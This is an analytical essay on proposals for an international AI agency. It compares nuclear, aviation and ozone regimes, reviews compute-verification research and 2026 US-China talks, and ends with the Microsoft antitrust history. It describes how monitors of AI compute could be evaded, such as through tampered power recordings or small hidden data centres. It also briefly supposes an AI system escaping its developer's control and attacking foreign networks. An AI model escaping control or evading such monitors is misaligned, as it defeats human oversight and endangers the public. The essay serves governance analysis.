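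On 13 November, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported Iran's position that it could not discuss monitoring while facing military threats. Six days later, inspectors still had no access, and Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Inspectors could estimate the stock to a tenth of a kilogram while they had access, but they had no means of their own to regain access after losing it.

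### What AI inspectors would count

AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium is computing hardware. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines for producing them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. An inspectorate could register chips as they leave the factory, follow them to data centres, and check how their owners use them.

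For AI, the equivalent of the significant quantity would be a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations above which a training run needs permission or is forbidden. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand. Experts disagree about the right threshold for plutonium by a factor of two or perhaps eight.

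Inspectors could then take stock of chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors verify it, and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. As with plutonium, small errors add up. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 would remain. An H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, the unexplained hours would allow about 5 × 10^23 operations a month, so two months' worth would be enough to break the strictest limit.

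A compute threshold also goes out of date because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. If the computing needed halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over three years to cover equally capable models. Each cut would bring more data centres under inspection and raise the cost.

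Copying is a bigger problem. A finished model is a file, and one made up of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model, because the original is still there.

Using a model also leaves few physical traces. Nuclear inspectors can swab a wall and find uranium particles that a peaceful plant has no reason to contain, but a chip may draw the same power whether it is helping a terrorist design a virus or helping a vaccine researcher. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more broadly that AI capabilities have no equivalent of nuclear material, and that an "IAEA for AI" could copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

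The nuclear bargain also puts the lightest duties on countries with nuclear weapons, which would be the wrong arrangement for AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items. A similar AI agreement would inspect nearly every country except the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.

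Defenders of the analogy reply that the IAEA did not start out with its present powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and argues that an AI agency could grow in the same way. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a complete system from the start. But the IAEA took forty years to get from its founding to the Additional Protocol, and plutonium stayed the same during that time, while AI is likely to keep changing.

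### Research on checking AI agreements

Scher and Thiergart write that international inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

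The fullest design comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They split the job into four parts: checking that declared models and outputs came about as their owners claim, checking that the models have the required properties, accounting for all use of known data centres, and making sure nobody has hidden ones. Six largely separate sources of evidence could serve these purposes:

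- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Their scheme also covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. That includes training a frontier model but could miss a small group running one stolen copy, a scenario close to the biological danger that worries Gates most.

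Researchers have begun testing the sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. His software learned the current patterns of permitted work, such as answering queries or sitting idle, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which he hid training among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

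These are strong results for one chip running a small model. But at the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine signals from many chips. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. He also found that the monitor could fail without warning if the operator had tampered with the recordings of permitted work.

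A different approach is to monitor the data centre's connections to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would compute a short code, or hash, from all the data going in and out. Inspectors would keep only the codes. Later they could pick some at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility, so the inspectors would never read the company's secrets. If an operator misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random checks would catch at least one false record with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 per cent, however much data the centre handled. The device is still a design. It would work only if somebody guarded the building against secret connections, and it would not cover data centres that inspectors do not know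 exist.

Finding hidden data centres may be the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can mostly find a site with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling at a 1,000-chip site looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a 100-chip site fits in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, so the strictest limit would be very hard to enforce against a country that already had a hidden stock of chips.

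The figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A government determined to conceal its sites could also hide larger ones. Tracking chips from the factory looks more promising than searching for buildings, at least for chips not yet made. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial, with on-site or video inspections to confirm that exported chips are where their buyers said they would be. This would test the methods before any treaty existed.

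Checking a model's abilities is a separate task. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run agreed tests and confirm that the tested model is the one its owner uses, without revealing the model to the tester. Even a test run this way could miss a dangerous ability, and they consider the science of testing to be at an early stage.

Most of this research also doesn't address what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave that question out. Iran's case suggests that responding to a violation could be harder than detecting it.

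### How aviation rules work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal, publishes common rules for aviation but does not license airlines and cannot ground an aircraft. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, leaves every country in charge of its own airspace and commits members to keeping their rules as uniform as they can. ICAO's rules appear in 19 annexes to the convention. Each rule is either a standard, which members regard as necessary for safe or regular flying, or a recommended practice, which they regard as desirable. A council of member states adopts the rules by a two-thirds majority, and they take effect unless most members object.

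A country that cannot or will not follow a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of the difference. When the council changes a standard, a country that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. This right to depart is something of a loophole, and some countries do not file the required notices. But it also makes it easier for governments to accept thousands of detailed rules, and the notices warn pilots and other countries where practice differs.

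Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well each member country supervises its own aviation industry. The auditors check whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working licensing system. They do not normally certify individual aircraft or airlines. If the auditors find an immediate danger that the country has not dealt with, ICAO issues a public warning called a significant safety concern.

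Other countries then apply the pressure. Members must recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates, but only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. After ICAO issued a warning about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered the country's safety rating. Thailand overhauled its regulator and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025. *Global governance*, an article by two Microsoft executives about lessons for AI, also stresses this combination of common standards, domestic enforcement and strong economic incentives (Smith and Crampton, 2024).

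The pressure works less well when a government breaks the rules on purpose. In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk, where police arrested a dissident journalist. ICAO's council condemned Belarus the following year but could do little else. The European Union had already closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines.

A system that relies on national regulators is also vulnerable to mistakes by a regulator that other countries trust. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and most other countries had largely relied on the regulator's approval. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

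### An aviation model for AI

Under an aviation model, each country would license its own AI developers and test their models, and an international body would audit the national regulators. This would appeal to the United States and China because neither would have to let foreign inspectors examine its companies' models. The auditors would review the regulator's laws, staff and procedures instead.

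In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues had already proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. These restrictions were meant to create the kind of market pressure that existed in aviation.

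That pressure would be weaker for AI, however. An airline needs permission to land abroad, but a model can reach foreign users through the internet or as a free download. Import bans would be hard to apply to goods made with AI, because customs officers cannot tell whether a product's designer used a chatbot. Blocking cloud services and chip sales would be easier. But the United States and China have the largest AI industries, so their regulators would most need auditing, and their big home markets would leave them with the least to fear from a bad result.

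Regulators would also find it harder to decide what AI standards should contain. Aviation authorities have a century of accidents to learn from, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage, but AI testers have much less evidence. A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years to adopt. If an AI standard took as long, developers might by then have replaced the models it covered several times.

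Letting countries depart from AI standards by notifying differences would be especially risky. A country that departs from a runway standard mainly endangers people who fly there, and airlines can stay away. But if a country declines to restrict models that help people build biological weapons, it also endangers countries that never accepted the exception. An AI treaty could allow exceptions for matters such as labelling or record-keeping and forbid them for the most dangerous abilities.

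### How the ozone treaty works

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the CFCs once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It limits each country's production and consumption of these chemicals. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments can calculate it without counting the products that contain the chemicals. Countries report their figures every year, and since the late 1990s the treaty has also required them to license imports and exports.

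The ozone treaty originally required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by about the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries got about ten extra years.

Panels of scientists and engineers made this tightening possible. They review the evidence at least every four years, including whether industry has workable substitutes. Governments can then use a procedure called an adjustment to lower the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to agree unanimously, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The new limits take effect six months after formal notice and bind every member, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires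 an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The treaty also used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then exporting CFCs to them, and later importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt non-members that obeyed the treaty's limits.

Under the ozone treaty, rich countries also pay into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. The fund has provided more than $4 billion since 1991, and rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China and India joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

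A committee of ten member countries handles breaches of the ozone treaty. It usually starts with help and a timetable, but the full membership can also issue warnings or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including trading rights. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs, other governments arranged financial help and restricted its exports. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

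The system still missed a serious violation. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that levels of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were falling more slowly than they should. Someone was making it again, and national reports had given no sign of it. A year later researchers traced roughly half of the increase in emissions, or somewhat more, to eastern China. Emissions dropped after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities carried out inspections.

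### An ozone model for AI

The ozone treaty could rely on national reports because there was an independent check on them: scientists anywhere can detect CFCs from a secret factory by sampling the air. A secret AI training run leaves nothing for a foreign laboratory to measure, so an AI agreement would need inspections or chip tracking instead.

It is also less obvious what governments would phase out with AI. Refrigerators keep food just as cold with other coolants, and some CFC makers could sell the substitutes. No harmless substitute exists for a general AI model, because the skills that make it dangerous in biology also make it useful in medicine.

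A phase-out would fit better if governments limited it to AI chips that lack security features for verification. Baker and colleagues note that these chips might need replacing if inspectors are to rely on features built into the hardware. The phase-out would apply to a physical product from a few manufacturers, and buyers could still get chips. But engineers have not yet developed secure chips that rival governments would trust, so the phase-out would have to wait until they do.

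The trade restrictions would carry over more directly. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that don't accept inspection, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on nuclear exports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that national governments, not the IAEA, control nuclear exports, sometimes together through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A world AI organisation would likewise depend on the chip-making countries to enforce its conditions, and it would lose leverage as other countries learned to make good chips.

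A fund could pay for regulators, testing laboratories and computing time in poorer countries. That would answer one objection to a small club of AI powers, that everyone else would carry the risks without sharing the benefits. Gates has not proposed such a fund.

The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure may be the most useful part to borrow for AI. A compute threshold written into a treaty would soon be out of date, and ratifying a new one could take years. If scientific panels reviewed the threshold every few months and governments could change it by a qualified vote, the rules might keep up with the technology. The United States and China might refuse to let other countries outvote them. A compromise could be based on the ozone treaty's double majority, for example by requiring a majority among the countries that build frontier models as well as among the rest.

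Researchers have also tended to propose combinations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, describes several proposals that join functions of the IAEA, ICAO and other bodies. It adds that where formal verification is impossible, states could still use openness and confidence-building measures, as they have in nuclear arms control.

A workable system for AI might combine inspectors at the largest data centres, audits of national regulators, and scientific panels that update the thresholds. It would be more effective at controlling the training of new frontier models than at controlling copies already in circulation, because none of the three existing systems deals with anything that people can duplicate for almost nothing.

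| Model | Object controlled | Method of checking | Penalty | Fit to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | State declarations, material accounting, inspections, seals, cameras and samples | Loss of aid or membership rights, and referral to the Security Council, where a veto can block action | Good for large stocks of chips, weak for small hidden sites and copied models |
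| Aviation standards (ICAO) | National supervision of airlines, aircraft and crews | Audits of national regulators and notices of differences | Public warnings, with flight restrictions imposed by other countries | Good for licensing and protecting company secrets, weak where AI services can cross borders without permission |
| Ozone treaty (Montreal Protocol) | Production and trade of listed chemicals | National reports and trade licences, backed by independent measurements of the air | Warnings and loss of trading rights, usually after an offer of help | Good for chip trade, funding and updating limits, weak because AI has few substitutes and no atmosphere to sample |

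## Whether governments would create such an organisation

Governments met often about AI in 2026, but they have not created a world body that can inspect an AI developer or order a country to restrain one. The new United Nations bodies study and discuss AI. The United States and China, whose cooperation Gates considers necessary, have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has offered to let the other's inspectors in.

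### What exists at the end of 2026

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who do not represent governments or companies, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel warned in a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, IISD reported. Its task is to record where scientists agree and disagree, and it does not prescribe policies, as a summary from Fudan University notes. The ozone treaty's expert panels have a similar job, but governments can respond to their findings by voting to tighten that treaty's limits, and no such procedure exists for AI.

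The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and does not negotiate or draft treaties. According to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), it received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff.

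Some national governments have more technical expertise. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, several founded AI safety institutes to test models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes. China was not a founding member. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, but the network has no power to require access to a model. The British and American institutes rely mainly on agreements with developers.

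In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and standards and help developing countries use AI. The plan he presented did not include inspectors. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times. These countries seem most likely to support an organisation based there.

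| Body or process | Can it inspect developers? | Can it set binding rules? | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | Assesses the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | Convenes governments and others once a year |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | No, though the two governments could negotiate some | Exchanges warnings and views |
| China's proposed organisation | Not in the 2025 proposal | Not in the 2025 proposal | Would coordinate standards and share technology |
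| Network of AI safety institutes | Only through its members, where a law or a company allows it | No | Compares tests and runs joint ones |

A few binding rules on AI apply across borders. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it lets governments exempt national security and creates no inspectorate. European Union law requires testing of some AI systems and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Neither gives anyone authority over a model that an American or Chinese company keeps for its own use.

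### What the United States and China want

The US and Chinese governments held three summits in 2026 before the end of November. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that they agreed to start official talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the meeting "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

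Soon after their September summit in Washington, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit had looked like another failure at first, when the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said it had produced "no specific new AI developments" (quoted in Mills (2026), *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The channel could be useful if, for example, an AI system escaped a company's control and began attacking foreign networks, since the victim might otherwise suspect a deliberate attack. It would work only if the government concerned knew about the incident and chose to report it.

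At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to set what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

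The American government is willing to discuss accidents and war but does not want an international authority over AI. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members. At the September summit Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills.

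The executive order of June 2026 is consistent with this, since it keeps pre-launch government testing voluntary and rules out licences. American officials could share test results with other governments if companies agreed, but could not promise that a bad result would stop a release. Congress could change that by law, and a president could replace the order. While the order stands, a world body with power to block releases would have more authority over American companies than their own government's testers do.

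Bessent also gave a strategic reason for avoiding limits. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

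China sounds keener on international rules than the United States. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that Xi used the Washington summit to call for safeguards and human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Supporting rules is also easier for China, because American companies lead at the frontier and would give up more by slowing down. Offering to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors would be better evidence of China's intentions, but it has not done so.

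Neither Washington nor Beijing trusts the other's motives much. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. But an analysis published by Fudan University (2026) after the May summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

### One organisation or many

Gates is reviving an idea that had lost support. In spring 2023 the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that "the search for a single institutional solution has faded", because AI's problems were too varied and involved too many different parties.

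The case for a central organisation is that one careless country can put every other country at risk. If a dangerous model is legal anywhere, people elsewhere may be able to use it. One organisation could also apply the same test to every developer, so no government would have to rely on a rival's assurances. Some supporters also want firm limits on development. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that no human would win a race to build superintelligence and that governments can restrain it, as they did with nuclear technology.

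Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument against centralisation in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution. They call efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. In their view, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for any single body to understand it all. They prefer a network of overlapping bodies, including standards organisations, safety institutes, groups of allies and the UN, each working with whichever governments and experts suit the task. They regard some duplication of work as an advantage, because governments could see which approach worked best and one failure would not disable the whole system.

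Kerry and colleagues' model is the internet, which has no central governing body. Private and public organisations agree on its technical standards, and data can take another route when one connection fails. Kerry and colleagues admit that the internet also spread harmful material and that engineers had to add much of its security later.

The internet comparison works well for finding dangers, where duplication helps because one success is enough. If three institutes test the same model independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a hidden ability, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.3^3, or about 97 per cent.

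A single failure to stop a dangerous release may be enough to do the harm. If 20 countries have developers capable of building the model, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of enforcing a ban, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. A central organisation would not automatically do better, but if its inspections and penalties raised each country's chance to 99 per cent, the combined chance would rise to about 82 per cent. So there is a good case for having both a network of testers and common rules for the few most dangerous abilities.

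In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues also described cooperation between the United States and China as tentative, narrow and concerned mainly with preventing accidental conflict involving autonomous weapons. The main results of the 2026 summits, an incident channel and a promise about military decisions, fit that description closely.

Supporters of UN leadership worry more about who gets a say. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, count 118 countries that have no part in existing international AI initiatives outside the UN, and more than 150 that have none of the computing hubs that AI depends on. They concede that rich-country clubs such as the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN brings every government together. They want the Global Dialogue to produce a "roadmap" with six annexes, one of which would set up a common system for testing frontier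 models. But governments would have to negotiate the annexes, and the Dialogue is a non-negotiating forum, so the General Assembly would have to give it a new mandate or start separate talks.

Guterres made a related argument about time in July 2026, when he warned that governments and the public would lose influence over the result if AI kept advancing before countries agreed on common rules (United Nations, 2026). A group of former presidents, Nobel laureates and AI scientists took a similar line in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, giving the UN an essential role and rejecting the claim that rivalry between countries should come before public safety. Their moral case is strong, but it gives a government that fears its rival no assurance that the rival will comply.

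Philanthropic funding might avoid some of the delay. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* proposes that donors pay for a prototype immediately, before governments agree on the full institution. Gates is unusually well placed to do this, because his foundation plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over the next 19 years. Donors could hire experts, develop tests and bring officials together, though they could not give a private institution the right to enter a data centre. Such an institution could still be valuable because governments now rely on information from the companies they are trying to govern, as Knight points out in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*.

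Finally, some governments prefer national control. A national regulator answers to an elected government and can use courts and police, which no international organisation has. National rules can also differ where countries want different things, for example on AI companions or jobs. Howse (2026) reports in *Gates’s call for AI coordination tests UK’s sector-led model* that Britain leaves most AI regulation to each sector's existing regulators, even after moving AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. National control also has an advantage at present, because laws in just two countries could cover most frontier developers. But each may hesitate to pass a strict law unless the other does the same.

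### Why two rivals might race when both prefer restraint

Game theory can clarify this problem. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to State A and the second is its value to State B.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
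| State A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains its developers (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by restraining their developers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises of restraint do not help, because each side does better by racing whether or not the other keeps its word.

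Verification can change the result even without penalties. Suppose both states agree to restraint, A cheats, and inspectors have a probability p of detecting the cheating early. If they do, B starts racing too and A gets 2 instead of 4. On average, A gets 4 − 2p from cheating and 3 from keeping the agreement, so cheating leaves A worse off if p is above one half.

A penalty lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If a state caught cheating also loses 2 points through sanctions, its average result falls to 4 − 4p, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once p is above one quarter. Weak inspection can therefore be enough if the penalty is heavy and certain. But no penalty works if inspectors never catch anyone, or if they catch a state only after it has gained a decisive lead.

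With this penalty and an even chance of detection, the table becomes:

| | State B restrains | State B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A restrains | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2 |
| State A races | 2, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

A state that cheats alone now averages 2, and the other state averages 1.5 because it sometimes discovers the cheating in time to respond. If both race, the agreement has collapsed and nobody imposes sanctions. A now does best to restrain if B restrains, but still does best to race if B races. The two states could end up both restraining or both racing, depending on what they expect of each other. On these numbers, A should restrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will restrain.

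Talks matter much more once there is some verification. Before that, A had a reason to race however much it trusted B. Now a little trust is enough for A to hold back, and regular meetings could provide it.

The numbers are illustrative, and governments may disagree about them. An American official who expects the United States to win might value a race at more than 3, in which case no inspection system would make restraint attractive. Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead suggest something like this view. A government that agreed with Aguirre would value winning at much less than 4, since it would expect to lose control of what it had built. If it feared this enough, it would restrain its developers without the threat of punishment. Convincing evidence that developers were losing control might therefore help an agreement more than a better-designed institution would.

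Real penalties would also be difficult to impose. The obvious American one is to withhold advanced chips, which the United States already does. It could offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, though AsiaOne reported Bessent's view that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own. China could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need. Both governments use these measures in trade disputes, so each would struggle to tell a penalty for breaking an AI agreement from ordinary economic pressure.

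### Whether cooperation gets harder with time

Gates wants the countries with leading developers to start meeting now because he thinks competition will make cooperation harder later. But in *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (Gates, 2026), the Italian translation of his August essay, he writes that he does not expect a credible worldwide slowdown because geopolitical and economic incentives push too strongly towards full speed. These views are in tension, because if competition is already strong enough to rule out a slowdown, it is too late to hold talks before the pressure arrives. Earlier in the year, at Davos, Gates had said global cooperation was at a "new low", according to NDTV's *Bill Gates On AI Job Threat, Global Risks*.

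He can hold both views if the talks are about something other than the speed of AI development. Racing to build the best model may bring a large advantage, but refusing to report an AI accident or to screen orders for dangerous DNA brings very little. A state would gain less by breaking rules on such subjects than from both sides keeping them, so the agreement would need little enforcement. This fits the 2026 summits, where the two governments made progress on incidents and human control of weapons but announced no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

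His claim that delay makes cooperation harder has some support. American control over advanced chips is a useful bargaining tool now, but it will weaken as China's own chips improve. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, so this may happen slowly. Companies are also borrowing and building because they assume they can release stronger models, so each year they and their investors have more reason to oppose limits.

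Recent events do not suggest that cooperation is becoming steadily harder, though. Between May and November 2026, the United States and China went from signing nothing on AI to announcing an incident channel and then promising guardrails, even as their competition over chips grew fiercer. These are small steps over only six months. Washington and Moscow also reached agreements during their nuclear arms race, when fear of a disaster made some possible that had not been before. They set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

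Waiting for a scare would be reckless, especially if the scare were a pandemic. A better argument for starting now is that verification takes years to develop. Governments could agree on a treaty quickly after a disaster, but they could not quickly invent trusted ways to check data centres or train enough inspectors. This work could begin without any agreement to slow down, and would be useful even if competition stayed as intense as it is today. Gates makes part of this argument when he writes that the framework will take years to build.

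Governments are therefore more likely to build parts of Gates's proposed organisation than to create it all at once. Shared tests and incident reports need only modest changes to what already exists, but compulsory inspections would require the United States to reverse its policy and China to accept foreign inspectors. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again and could agree on which AI incidents each side must report and how quickly.

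## The Microsoft antitrust case and Gates's standing to call for rules

Gates is asking governments to restrain some of the world's most powerful technology companies. He ran one of them, Microsoft, in the 1990s, and American courts ruled that it had broken the law to protect its monopoly. Critics hold this record against him, and he has conceded that it may make him a flawed messenger. But people tend to remember the case as it stood in 2000, before appeal judges overturned much of the ruling.

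### How a browser could threaten Windows

The Justice Department sued Microsoft in July 1994 over its contracts with computer makers and software developers. That suit ended in a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. On 18 May 1998 the department and a group of states sued Microsoft again, mainly over its efforts to defeat Navigator, a web browser from a young company, Netscape.

Windows then had more than 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), seven judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described what protected that share. Most buyers wanted the operating system with the most applications, and most developers wrote for the system with the most buyers. Windows had over 70,000 applications, so even a better rival would have struggled to get started.

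The judges accepted that Microsoft may have won this position fairly, and having a monopoly is legal in the United States. The main offence in the case was monopoly maintenance, which means keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals instead of competing on merit.

Navigator worried Microsoft because developers could build programs on top of it. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson called such software "middleware" in his *Findings of Fact* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Middleware runs on an operating system but gives developers its own ready-made blocks of code. A program that relied only on Navigator's blocks would have run on any computer with Navigator, whatever its operating system. Buyers could then have chosen an operating system on quality and price. Java, a programming language and set of tools from Sun Microsystems, posed a similar threat.

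All of this was some way off. Jackson thought middleware would need several years before it put any pressure on the price of Windows.

### What Microsoft did to keep rivals out

In the 1990s, a browser company's two cheap ways to reach people were to get its browser onto new computers or into internet providers' software. Microsoft went a long way towards closing both.

Microsoft's Windows licence forbade computer makers to remove the icon for the company's own browser, Internet Explorer, or to change what customers saw when they first switched on the machine. Makers could still add Netscape Navigator, but many feared that two browsers would confuse novices and lead to expensive support calls. In March 1997 Hewlett-Packard complained to Microsoft that problems with Windows caused a third of the support calls it received, and said it would choose another supplier if it had one. Microsoft later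 took Internet Explorer off the list of programs that Windows 98 users could uninstall, and mixed the browser's code with code that Windows needed to run.

Microsoft also made exclusive deals with fourteen of the fifteen biggest internet access providers in North America. AOL, for example, agreed to supply other browsers to no more than 15 per cent of its subscribers, and only to those who asked.

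Gates did some of this himself. By 1997 many people doubted Apple would survive, and its customers depended on the Macintosh version of Microsoft Office. When Apple made Navigator its standard browser, Gates phoned Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation of Mac Office. Within a month Apple had agreed to make Internet Explorer the default, and Microsoft had promised to keep updating Mac Office for at least five years.

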